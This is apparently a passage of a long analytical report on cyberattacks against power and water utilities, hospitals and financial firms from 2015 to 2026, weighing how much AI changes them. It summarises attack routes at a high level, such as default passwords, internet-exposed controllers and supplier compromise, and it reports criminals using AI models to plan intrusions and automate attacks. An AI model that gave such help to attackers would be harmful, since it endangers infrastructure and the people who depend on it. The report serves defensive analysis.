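Finance has the most at stake, because so many of its transactions depend on cryptographic proof of who sent them. Someone who could forge a bank's signatures would not need a flaw in its software to send orders in its name. The risk is probably lower for the code a chip card sends to its bank, which uses a shared secret key, than for the public-key methods that protect web connections and let some terminals check a card without contacting the bank. The move to post-quantum standards is mainly meant to replace public-key methods.

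Regulators have reacted quickly. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026), and New York's financial regulator asked firms to find systems, including their suppliers', that rely on vulnerable cryptography. The move could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Up to $25 Billion Bill* (2026). The change is expensive but feasible, because banks can spread the work across systems they already update regularly.

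For hospitals, keeping data secret may be a more pressing problem than checking who is giving an order. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A medical history can embarrass or endanger a patient for life, whereas a stolen payment authorisation loses its value within minutes. Moving to new cryptography protects only the records that a hospital sends afterwards.

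A water controller that uses basic Modbus has no cryptography to break, so the December findings do not make the controller itself weaker. Its operator may still depend on public-key cryptography in the remote-access gateway that blocks outsiders and in the signatures that show a software update is genuine. If those protections fail, the controller's lack of authentication matters more.

Power and water utilities will also find the transition to post-quantum cryptography harder than banks will. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) predicted "a significant and enduring challenge" because industrial equipment lasts a long time and uses encryption differently. A presidential order now requires federal agencies to finish the transition by 2030 instead of 2035, but the deadline does not cover most utilities. A utility that buys controllers in 2027 may still be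 using them in the 2040s, so it needs equipment whose cryptography the manufacturer can replace after installation.

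## What do attacks on power and water systems show?

Attackers have rarely needed advanced methods to disrupt power and water systems. In the best-documented incidents between 2015 and 2026, they mostly logged in with stolen, reused or factory-set passwords, or reached controllers that owners had left open to the internet. Investigators have not shown that any of these attacks depended on a flaw that was unknown at the time. Most physical effects lasted only hours, largely because staff could run the equipment by hand.

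### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They had got in through infected email attachments, then spent about six months stealing passwords and learning how the companies ran the grid. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also wiped computers and damaged communication equipment, so the companies were still running some substations manually two months later.

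On 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for just over an hour. The attackers had written a program that used the grid's own protocols to send commands to circuit breakers. These protocols did not check who had sent a command. In 2019 the industrial security company Dragos argued that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment. Without the relays, restoring the power could have caused lasting damage, but this part of the attack failed because of mistakes in the program.

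Attribution is stronger for these two blackouts than for any later attack described here. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over both. Security companies call the officers' unit Sandworm. No court has tried the case.

### Ten months inside a Massachusetts utility

The Chinese state-linked group Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in 2023 inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, which helped investigate, found that the intruders had copied documents about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. They caused no outage, and the utility removed them and redesigned its network.

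The US government says the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies. US officials have warned that the group may be keeping its access for use in a conflict, such as one over Taiwan (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The stolen documents fit that explanation, since a map of a small town's grid has little commercial value, but they do not prove it.

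### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Losing all the farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

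At every site, the combined firewall and remote-access gateway was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second form of authentication. The attackers erased most of the evidence of how they got in. Some of the gateways had been vulnerable to serious known flaws in the past, so CERT Polska could not rule out that the attackers had exploited one. It noted that companies in the industry often reuse accounts at several sites, so one stolen password could have opened many gateways.

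Much of the equipment behind the gateways still had its factory passwords, but the owner had changed the password on some computers that displayed the state of a substation. The attackers failed to guess the new password and left those computers undamaged.

The same attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network as early as March 2025, stealing passwords and studying its industrial systems. On 29 December the attackers launched data-wiping malware. Security software detected the file changes and stopped the malware on more than 100 machines, then blocked a modified version later that day. The attackers still overwrote data on at least one server.

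The wiper that investigators suspect AI wrote was found at a manufacturing company that the attackers hit on the same day, not at a power plant. One part of it had a different style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. Its author apparently chose a method meant to destroy files faster than overwriting them completely, but it was slower in practice. If AI did write the wiper, the attackers gained little from the help.

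### A second Polish plant, reached through a mobile network

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published on 8 August, disclosed another attack from the same morning. At about 7 a.m., a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people lost the use of its steam turbine and the system that treats water for its industrial process. The attackers had stopped the controllers and set passwords that locked staff out. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

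The attackers had come from one of the wind farms through a private mobile network, part of a phone company's network reserved for one customer's devices. The local grid operator used it to communicate with the sites it supervised. A faulty configuration let any device on the network contact any other, and a controller at the heating plant still had its factory password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route into operational technology (OT). It found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

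After the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) suggested private mobile networks as one way to keep outsiders from reaching modems. That advice is sound only if the network also isolates its devices from one another. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* recommends treating a private network that the plant does not control as if it were the internet.

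The plant's staff did not at first suspect an attack because contractors were doing maintenance that day. The company blamed the contractors' engineers and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but destroyed their logs. Without the attacks on the wind farms, the shutdown might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

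The evidence points to Russia, but less clearly to a particular agency. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind the first attacks largely matched those used by a group called Static Tundra, which the FBI links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The wiper resembled Sandworm's earlier ones, but not closely enough to show that Sandworm took part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* nevertheless describes the January report as attributing the attack to Sandworm.

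Press reports also describe an attack that shut a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. If the reports are right, the shutdown lasted longer than either Ukrainian blackout, though losing one small plant does not necessarily cut off anyone's electricity. There is too little public evidence to say with confidence how the attackers got in.

### Water: from defaced screens to altered safety controls

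On 25 November 2023, attackers shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. They also put an anti-Israel message on the controller's screen because an Israeli company made the device. Staff switched to manual operation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack caused no major disruption.

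The controller was a model that attackers were reaching over the internet with factory passwords, according to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint government advisory. The advisory attributes the campaign, which compromised at least 75 American devices, to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

About two weeks after the Aliquippa attack, the factory password received an official vulnerability number and CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue therefore includes at least one flaw that an owner could have removed by changing a password.

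A second Iran-linked campaign went beyond defacing screens, causing some victims disruption and financial loss. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued in April and updated on 22 July, describes attacks since at least March on water, energy and local government. The attackers reached badly configured controllers over the internet, using the manufacturers' ordinary programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, changed or deleted parts of them and falsified what operators saw on their screens.

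At one site, the attackers installed a program that kept the equipment working normally but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found that changes had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a system could become dangerous without its operators noticing. This is the most worrying detail in the American cases, because operators have little reason to switch to manual control while the screen looks normal.

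The security company Trend Micro contrasts the campaign with 2023, when changing the factory password was a simple fix. According to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, Iran-linked attackers had also exploited a known flaw that let them bypass authentication on one manufacturer's controllers, and the manufacturer had no patch for it. Owners had to block access to those controllers instead.

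### The July 2026 attacks on water utilities

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, towns across Minnesota found they had lost control of water equipment. In Braham, which has about 1,700 residents, the treatment plant's pump stopped. The town asked people to save water and drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control. The pump was running again within a couple of hours. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. According to the security company Field Effect, the Minnesota attacks did not affect drinking-water quality or lead to any boil-water notices.

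The worst known case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where a pumping station failed overnight. The county told people to boil their water because low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The utility serves 300,000 people and restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran’s Water Signal*.

The attackers reached controllers that were open to the internet and changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the utilities out. The FBI and EPA said that utilities had reported lost pressure and flooding. The effect on each site depended partly on whether its controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

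The number of victims depends on who is counting and what they include.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and EPA, 30 July | States where water utilities had reported incidents to the FBI | At least 7 |
| CSIS | States and municipalities affected | At least 12 states and 100 municipalities |
| CISA, August | Internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July | Over 100 |
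| Musheno, 18 August | Attacks by state, mainly from press reports | 55 in 9 states |

CISA's figure, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, counts systems that attackers targeted, so it does not show how many lost control of a pump. Musheno (2026) also graded each attack's severity in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a tally for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Only the Clayton County attack reached medium, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

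Minnesota accounts for 36 of the 55 attacks in that tally. Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers chose the state because it mattered in the year's elections and President Trump often blames its Democratic government. It is at least as plausible that a few contractors left the same weakness in many towns, since the FBI had noted that several victims had similar equipment set up by outside companies. Minnesota may also have been better than other states at recognising and reporting the attacks.

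### Was Iran behind the July attacks?

American agencies formally blamed Iran-affiliated attackers for the campaign that began in the spring, but GZERO Media (2026) reported that by 13 August none had formally blamed Iran for the July attacks. Federal officials reportedly thought Iran was the likely culprit, according to Landers and Hudgins in *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*. McLaughlin quotes an unnamed expert who said intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard, but readers cannot check that intelligence.

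Accounts also conflict on whether anyone claimed responsibility. On 12 August, McLaughlin wrote that neither Iran nor its well-known hacking groups had done so. CSIS wrote that CyberAv3ngers had claimed the attacks and called them a warning to the United States. The group may have made the claim after McLaughlin wrote, but it would be weak evidence anyway, because the group has falsely claimed attacks in Israel before.

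The blogger cyberwarrior76 argues in *No Exploit Required* that analysts connected the July attacks to the Iranian campaign only because both hit the same sector at about the same time. The methods do differ. The spring attackers copied and rewrote controllers' programs, while the July attackers mostly locked owners out. But at least one July victim found altered programs at several sites, so the difference is less sharp.

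On 30 November, the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on CyberAv3ngers, a group it says has targeted water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The group had spent 18 months setting up rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). All five servers that IntelFusions lists also appear in the federal advisory on the spring campaign. The overlap ties the group to that campaign, although the researchers may have started from the government's list. The FBI and EPA listed no servers in their July notice, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the lockouts.

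The July attacks were therefore probably Iranian, but the public evidence is weaker than for the spring campaign. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) goes further and treats CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier water attacks.

The new research also qualifies CSIS's view that the July attacks were opportunistic and poorly planned. If the same group was responsible, it had prepared for a long time but still attacked whatever targets were easy to reach. Such attackers can target even unimportant utilities.

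### Oldsmar, the attack that probably wasn't

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a chemical that reduces acidity, jump to more than a hundred times its normal level. He corrected it at once. Three days later the county sheriff told reporters that a hacker had tried to poison the water, and Oldsmar became a standard example of the danger to small utilities.

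The FBI later said it had been unable to confirm that an outside intrusion caused the change. In 2023 the former city manager called the episode a non-event and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. Whatever the cause, the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and the plant had other checks on the water's chemistry.

Counting Oldsmar as an attack overstates how often hackers try to poison water. At the second Polish plant, staff first mistook a real attack for an error. Investigators corrected both records only after months or years, so a count of recent incidents could still rise or fall.

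### How many attacks needed a new exploit?

AI played a large part in an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Unidentified attackers broke into the utility between December 2025 and February 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the intrusion, and most were malicious scripts that AI had written, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The attackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write tools and list likely passwords, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse what they had collected. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the AI's work took place in the utility's office systems. Dragos did not report any physical damage.

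The table sorts the incidents by the main weakness that investigators identified. It leaves out Oldsmar.

| Main weakness | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Default, reused or stolen passwords | Ukraine 2015; Aliquippa 2023; Polish wind and solar farms, large heating plant and smaller heating plant, 2025 | 5 |
| Controllers open to the internet | Iran-linked campaign from spring 2026; July 2026 water attacks | 2 |
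| Known flaw without a patch installed | Littleton 2023 | 1 |
| Protocol that did not check the sender | Kyiv 2016 | 1 |
| Previously unknown flaw | None confirmed | 0 |
| Unclear | Monterrey 2025–26; British plant 2026 | 2 |

The categories overlap. Aliquippa's controller had a factory password and was also open to the internet, and the Iran-linked attackers of 2026 sometimes used a known flaw as well. The table also counts each campaign once regardless of size, even though the July attacks reached more than 100 systems. If it counted individual sites instead, controllers open to the internet would easily rank first.

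Attackers clearly exploited a weakness in software or a protocol, rather than a password or an open connection, in only three of the eleven incidents. The Kyiv attackers wrote a program that abused the grid's protocols. The Littleton intruders exploited a known flaw, as did some of the Iran-linked attackers. In the other incidents, the attackers could mostly use a login page or the manufacturer's own software. Some of them also wrote harmful code, such as the wipers and corrupted controller software in Poland, but they used it only after logging in. It is unclear whether any of the AI-written scripts at Monterrey exploited a flaw.

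The count of zero for unknown flaws may be too low, because attackers who use such flaws are harder to catch. In Poland, the attackers obtained the password of a mobile router whose installer had replaced the factory password. CERT Polska could not establish how they got it or whether they had exploited a flaw in the router. Even if a few cases like that involved an unknown flaw, the broader pattern would hold, since the same attackers got into most of the other equipment with factory passwords.

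### What would AI have changed?

Faster exploit writing would have made little difference to most of these attacks, because the attackers used passwords, open controllers or, at Littleton, a flaw that already had a patch.

AI would have helped more with learning how the equipment worked. The 2015 attackers spent about six months inside the Ukrainian companies. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers spent a week studying the network and still failed to connect to some of the motor controls, probably because they had not studied them thoroughly enough. In the *PLCBench* experiments, AI agents did much of this work on a single controller in under an hour, though they did not have to break in first. Shorter preparation would also leave defenders less time to notice the intrusion. Staff at the large Polish plant had about nine months between the first suspicious activity and the wiper.

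The July attacks show what a campaign can achieve with little understanding of its targets. Attackers can lock out a pump's owner without knowing what the pump does, but they need that knowledge to override safety limits unnoticed. If AI made that knowledge easy to get, attackers could do to a hundred towns what the spring attackers did to one victim. Nobody has publicly documented such a combination of the skill and scale effects yet.

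AI could also help automated attacks continue after a setback. The attackers in the Polish case had automated some of their destruction, but when an attempt failed on one device, they did not go on to the remaining devices in that part of the network. AI-assisted attackers who adapt quickly after a failure, as described in the FBI's December notice, might have damaged more equipment. They would still have had to find a password or a flaw for each well-protected device.

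Some attackers who target industrial systems appear to be adopting AI tools. In August, the FBI and four partner agencies warned of AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. In November, IntelFusions reported that Iranian hackers who target operational technology (OT) had started using AI in their work. The FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their notice about the July attacks on water systems, and the attackers could have carried them out without it.

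An attacker's purpose also limits how much AI matters. Alex Orleans of the email security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's cyberattacks seem aimed more at psychological effects than at outright destruction. Brief stoppages in many towns may be enough for that, and AI would mainly help attackers reach more towns. An attacker who wanted a long blackout would gain more from AI's help with unfamiliar equipment, but would also have to defeat the manual controls that restored power in Ukraine.

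Monitoring may remain useful against both kinds of attacker, since security software stopped the wiper at the large Polish plant. Many small waterworks have no such software. In Braham, workers discovered the attack because the pump had stopped.

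## What do attacks on hospitals and financial firms show?

Attackers have mostly got into hospitals and financial firms the way they got into power and water systems, by using stolen passwords, going through a supplier or deceiving an employee. Only a few of the best-known incidents depended on a software flaw, but these hit far more organisations at once. The worst harm in healthcare came when computers stopped and doctors had to delay treatment. Financial firms mainly lost money and data, and most customers could still use their accounts. Investigators found signs of AI in several attacks on financial firms in autumn 2026.

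### WannaCry: the patch was already out

On 12 May 2017 a ransomware program called WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting the files on each computer it reached and demanding payment to unlock them. It copied itself from one vulnerable Windows computer to the next without anyone having to open an email. It hit England's National Health Service (NHS) hard, although there is no sign that its makers targeted hospitals.

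The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 English health trusts, most of which run hospitals, and forced five hospitals to divert ambulances, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together'*. Infected machines locked staff out at only 37 of those trusts. The others were disrupted in other ways, for example by shutting down systems as a precaution. The NHS confirmed 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000, according to Silicon Republic's *WannaCry ransomware attack on NHS was easily preventable*.

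Microsoft had published a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the WannaCry attack. The NHS's own IT body sent critical alerts in March and April, according to *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The government had also told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from old software such as Windows XP. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, though people often blame XP for the damage. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, so the machines' owners could have installed the patch. Trusts could also have kept WannaCry out without patching, by properly managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

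Faster exploit development would have made this attack worse. If the attack had come three days after the patch, it would also have hit trusts that took a month to install the patch.

### Change Healthcare and Synnovis: one supplier, many hospitals

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to log in to one of its remote-access systems, which did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the company's files.

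Pharmacies across the country could not check patients' insurance, so some patients had to pay full price or wait for their medicine. Hospitals could not send bills. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care. Most of these hospitals could have done little to prevent the attack. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom but still lost control of the stolen data, which covered about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

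Synnovis analyses blood samples for several London hospitals. Ransomware disabled its computers on 3 June 2024, and the two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other planned procedures. Doctors could not match blood types quickly and had to use O-type blood, which suits most patients, until the national stock ran low. There is no clear public account of how the attackers got in.

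The attack on Synnovis is the best-documented case of a cyberattack harming patients. NHS records link it to about 170 cases of harm, most of them minor. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Doctors can rarely connect a single death to a computer failure, so researchers who study deaths during hospital attacks compare large groups of patients.

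### Stryker: a supplier of devices

Hospitals also depend on the companies that make their equipment. On 11 March 2026 attackers wiped data from thousands of computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and briefly disabled its electronic ordering. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they abused the system Stryker used to manage its employees' devices. Such systems can erase a lost laptop remotely, so anyone who takes control of one can erase every device it manages without needing a flaw in the devices themselves.

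The NHS reported that the attack had affected some of its orders and that it was using an interim ordering system. Hospitals with stock could wait, but an attack that stopped a sole supplier for longer would be more serious.

Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility the same day and called the attack retaliation for a strike on a girls' school in Iran, according to Reuters (2026). Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that no cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role that day. Handala also said it had taken 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no indication of that, according to Paubox, a company that sells email security to healthcare organisations. Groups that want publicity have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims are poor evidence of what they did.

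### Hospitals in autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances to other hospitals for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Staff received an alert to turn off and unplug every desktop computer, according to Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*. The system runs the state's only top-level trauma centre, so some patients had no equivalent place to go. EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) also reports a claimed theft of patient and employee data.

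Smaller hospitals had similar trouble and often took longer to recover. The hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, kept its emergency room open but diverted critical patients and switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). In Missouri, an outage at Cedar County Memorial Hospital interrupted access to records and the transfer of scans. A ransomware group claimed the attack, but the hospital had not confirmed ransomware or data theft, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026).

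Two more cases followed in November. A California hospital took its systems offline after an incident, and its pharmacy warned of prescription delays (Topping, 2026, *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*). A New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances and postponed elective care over a suspected cyberattack (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). The public accounts of these five cases do not explain how anyone got in, and there is little evidence for or against AI involvement.

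An attack on the French blood service is more unusual because it reached physical equipment. On 1 November an intruder changed the settings of some of the service's cold rooms, according to Xinhua's *France* (2026). Blood must stay within a narrow temperature range, so a wrong setting could spoil stock without anyone touching a medical device. The same wave of intrusions also hit supermarket refrigerators in more than a dozen countries, according to Birchall's *The weaknesses that cost Binance $6.3 billion are already hitting Europe's banks* (2026). The manufacturer said most of the affected controllers were older models that no longer received security updates. Hospitals may overlook their refrigerators even if they carefully track their scanners and pumps.

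| Incident | Time to restore service | Cost | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, NHS, May 2017 | About a week | £92 million, by a 2018 government estimate | North Korea, according to Britain and the US |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Weeks for most services, about nine months for the last | About $3 billion in 2024 | A criminal ransomware group |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Several months | About £33 million | A criminal ransomware group |
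| Stryker, March 2026 | About a month | A material loss in the first quarter, but no expected change to the year's forecast | Claimed by Handala |
| University of New Mexico, October 2026 | Two hours for ambulances, at least a day for appointments | Not public | Not public |

The cost figures cover different things. The NHS figure is mostly spending on IT after the attack, while UnitedHealth's includes lost business. None of the figures includes a cost for delayed treatment.

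### Stealing money from banks

In February 2016 thieves sent payment orders worth $951 million from the central bank of Bangladesh to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. They had got in through infected emails about a year earlier, then studied how staff made payments and stole their passwords. The orders passed Swift's checks because they came from the bank's own system. Bangladeshi investigators said that the bank had no firewall protecting the computers that sent the orders.

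About a tenth of the money the thieves tried to transfer left the account. The New York bank held up most of the orders, partly because some contained a word that also appeared on a sanctions list. A misspelt name led another bank to question a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka, and that money was recovered. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. The thieves had defeated one bank's security, but international payments pass through several banks, and staff at any of them can stop a payment.

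A French bank suffered a similar theft ten years later. On 4 November 2026, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa disclosed that attackers had entered its systems through an outside supplier's platform and used the group's own accounts to send money to other banks. According to Xinhua, the thieves could then have converted the money into cryptocurrency. The bank put the sum at about €100 million and was trying to recover it, according to Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026), and French authorities opened an investigation. Customers lost no money, but some of their transfers arrived late.

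### A shared supplier stops hundreds of banks

An attack on C-Edge Technologies, which provides banking software to small lenders in India, interrupted service much more widely. When ransomware hit the company at the end of July 2024, the operator of India's retail payment systems cut it off from the network to keep the infection from spreading. Customers of nearly 300 small banks could not make electronic payments or use cash machines for about a day. The security company CloudSEK traced the attack to a badly configured server at one of C-Edge's partners.

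The banks had not necessarily made any mistake. Together they handled only about 0.5% of the country's payment volume, but for a village with one bank the outage was nearly total. The payment operator caused the outage deliberately and probably prevented a larger one, since an infection that spread to the national payment system could have stopped far more transactions.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange for buying, selling and storing digital currencies. According to Binance's incident report, the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer's tool that the attackers had tampered with. The company noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learnt what he did and who he worked with, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview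 led to its $6.3B hack*.

In September a second engineer, who was looking for a job, interviewed with a company that did not exist and downloaded malicious code that he thought was part of the selection process. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. Nine days later they started the theft with stolen credentials. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still making transfers nearly four hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance said that suspending withdrawals was not enough to stop them and that it had to devise new procedures for revoking their permissions.

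The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*, 2026). North Korea denies it. The thieves moved the money through thousands of transactions that appeared to be automated (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

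Public accounts of the theft describe attackers misusing an AI tool that belonged to Binance, but they do not describe AI finding a flaw or writing an exploit. An internal assistant that can act on many systems is useful to intruders as well as staff. The other steps relied on deception and stolen credentials, and the preparation took nearly five months.

### How far does an exchange stand for a bank?

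Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said after the theft that banks were in a worse position than exchanges. Ryan Kirkley, who runs a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for banks, said the average bank could not stay secure. Birchall reports both remarks. Zhao has an interest in presenting Binance's loss as a problem banks share, and Kirkley sells an alternative to banks' existing technology.

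The comparison holds for how attackers get in. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Birchall that traditional financial firms have the same weaknesses, and named their long supply chains and ageing systems. The Arkéa theft supports her claim. Bank staff also look for new jobs, and some can approve large payments.

It holds much less well for the amount thieves can take. Whoever controls the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can send its contents anywhere, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. A bank can block or reverse many payments, and other banks check them too. Arkéa lost about $112 million, less than 2% of the Binance total. Thieves can still escape the banks' controls once the money reaches a cryptocurrency exchange, and those who robbed Arkéa may have used cryptocurrency to do so.

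Crypto exchanges and banks also recover differently. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion within five days, which shows that transfers on a public record are easier to trace than cash, and it promised to cover customers' losses. Customers still withdrew about $5 billion, according to *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist* (Popowicz, 2026). A bank facing such a rush could usually borrow from its central bank, and deposit insurance gives most customers less reason to withdraw their money. Of the views Birchall collected, the one that best fits the evidence came from Vivien Mura of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, who said that banks are better placed to absorb an attack but "not necessarily better at preventing one".

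| Incident | Effect on service | Loss | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | Little effect on the public | $81 million, of which the bank recovered a small part | North Korea, according to US prosecutors |
| C-Edge, July 2024 | Payments stopped at nearly 300 small banks for about a day | Not public | A ransomware group, according to CloudSEK |
| Binance, October 2026 | Withdrawals stopped, then reopened in stages from 1 November | About $6.3 billion before recoveries | North Korea, according to the FBI |
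| Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, November 2026 | Some transfers delayed | About €100 million before recoveries | Not public |

The date Binance's withdrawals reopened comes from *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026), an article on a small cryptocurrency news site.

### Attacks on banks in which investigators found AI

South Korea has the best-documented cases. From the start of October 2026, attackers stole about 100,000 personal records from 16 financial firms, including banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulator suspected that AI agents drove the attacks. The records included names, contact details and some resident registration numbers, which Koreans use to prove their identity.

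*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of a program that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities and plan a route into a network. These traces are more direct evidence of AI use than the speed of the attacks. They show that the attackers used the program, but not how much of the work it did or whether they could have succeeded without it. The attackers had not been identified at the time.

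The attackers got into Shinhan Bank through a service for loan recruiters, who find borrowers for the bank, and exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea's Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Judging by these numbers, the attackers seem to have taken whatever data they could reach through each weak point. Small hauls become worthwhile when a tool can test many systems with little effort, as expected from the scale effect.

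Loan recruiters' services are separate from the core systems that hold a bank's accounts, and may get less attention from its security staff. The stolen details could still cause losses, because someone who knows a customer's income and loan limit can convincingly impersonate a loan adviser. *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud* (Jun, 2026) describes the government's attempt to prevent such scams.

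A security start-up found a larger campaign in Latin America, in which a group called CyberCartel used AI agents to attack more than 400 financial targets, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* goes further in its headline, which claims the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions. That is a much more serious claim, and start-ups that sell protection against AI attacks benefit from it, but either version would be strong evidence of the campaign's scale.

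India's cyber agency described attacks closer to the Bangladesh Bank theft. It warned in November that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Preparing for a theft used to include months of learning how a bank approves its payments. An AI agent that can read a company's documents and messages may shorten that work, just as the agents in *PLCBench* shortened the work of understanding a controller. The warning alone does not show how much time these attackers saved.

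### Stolen data, stolen money and stopped services

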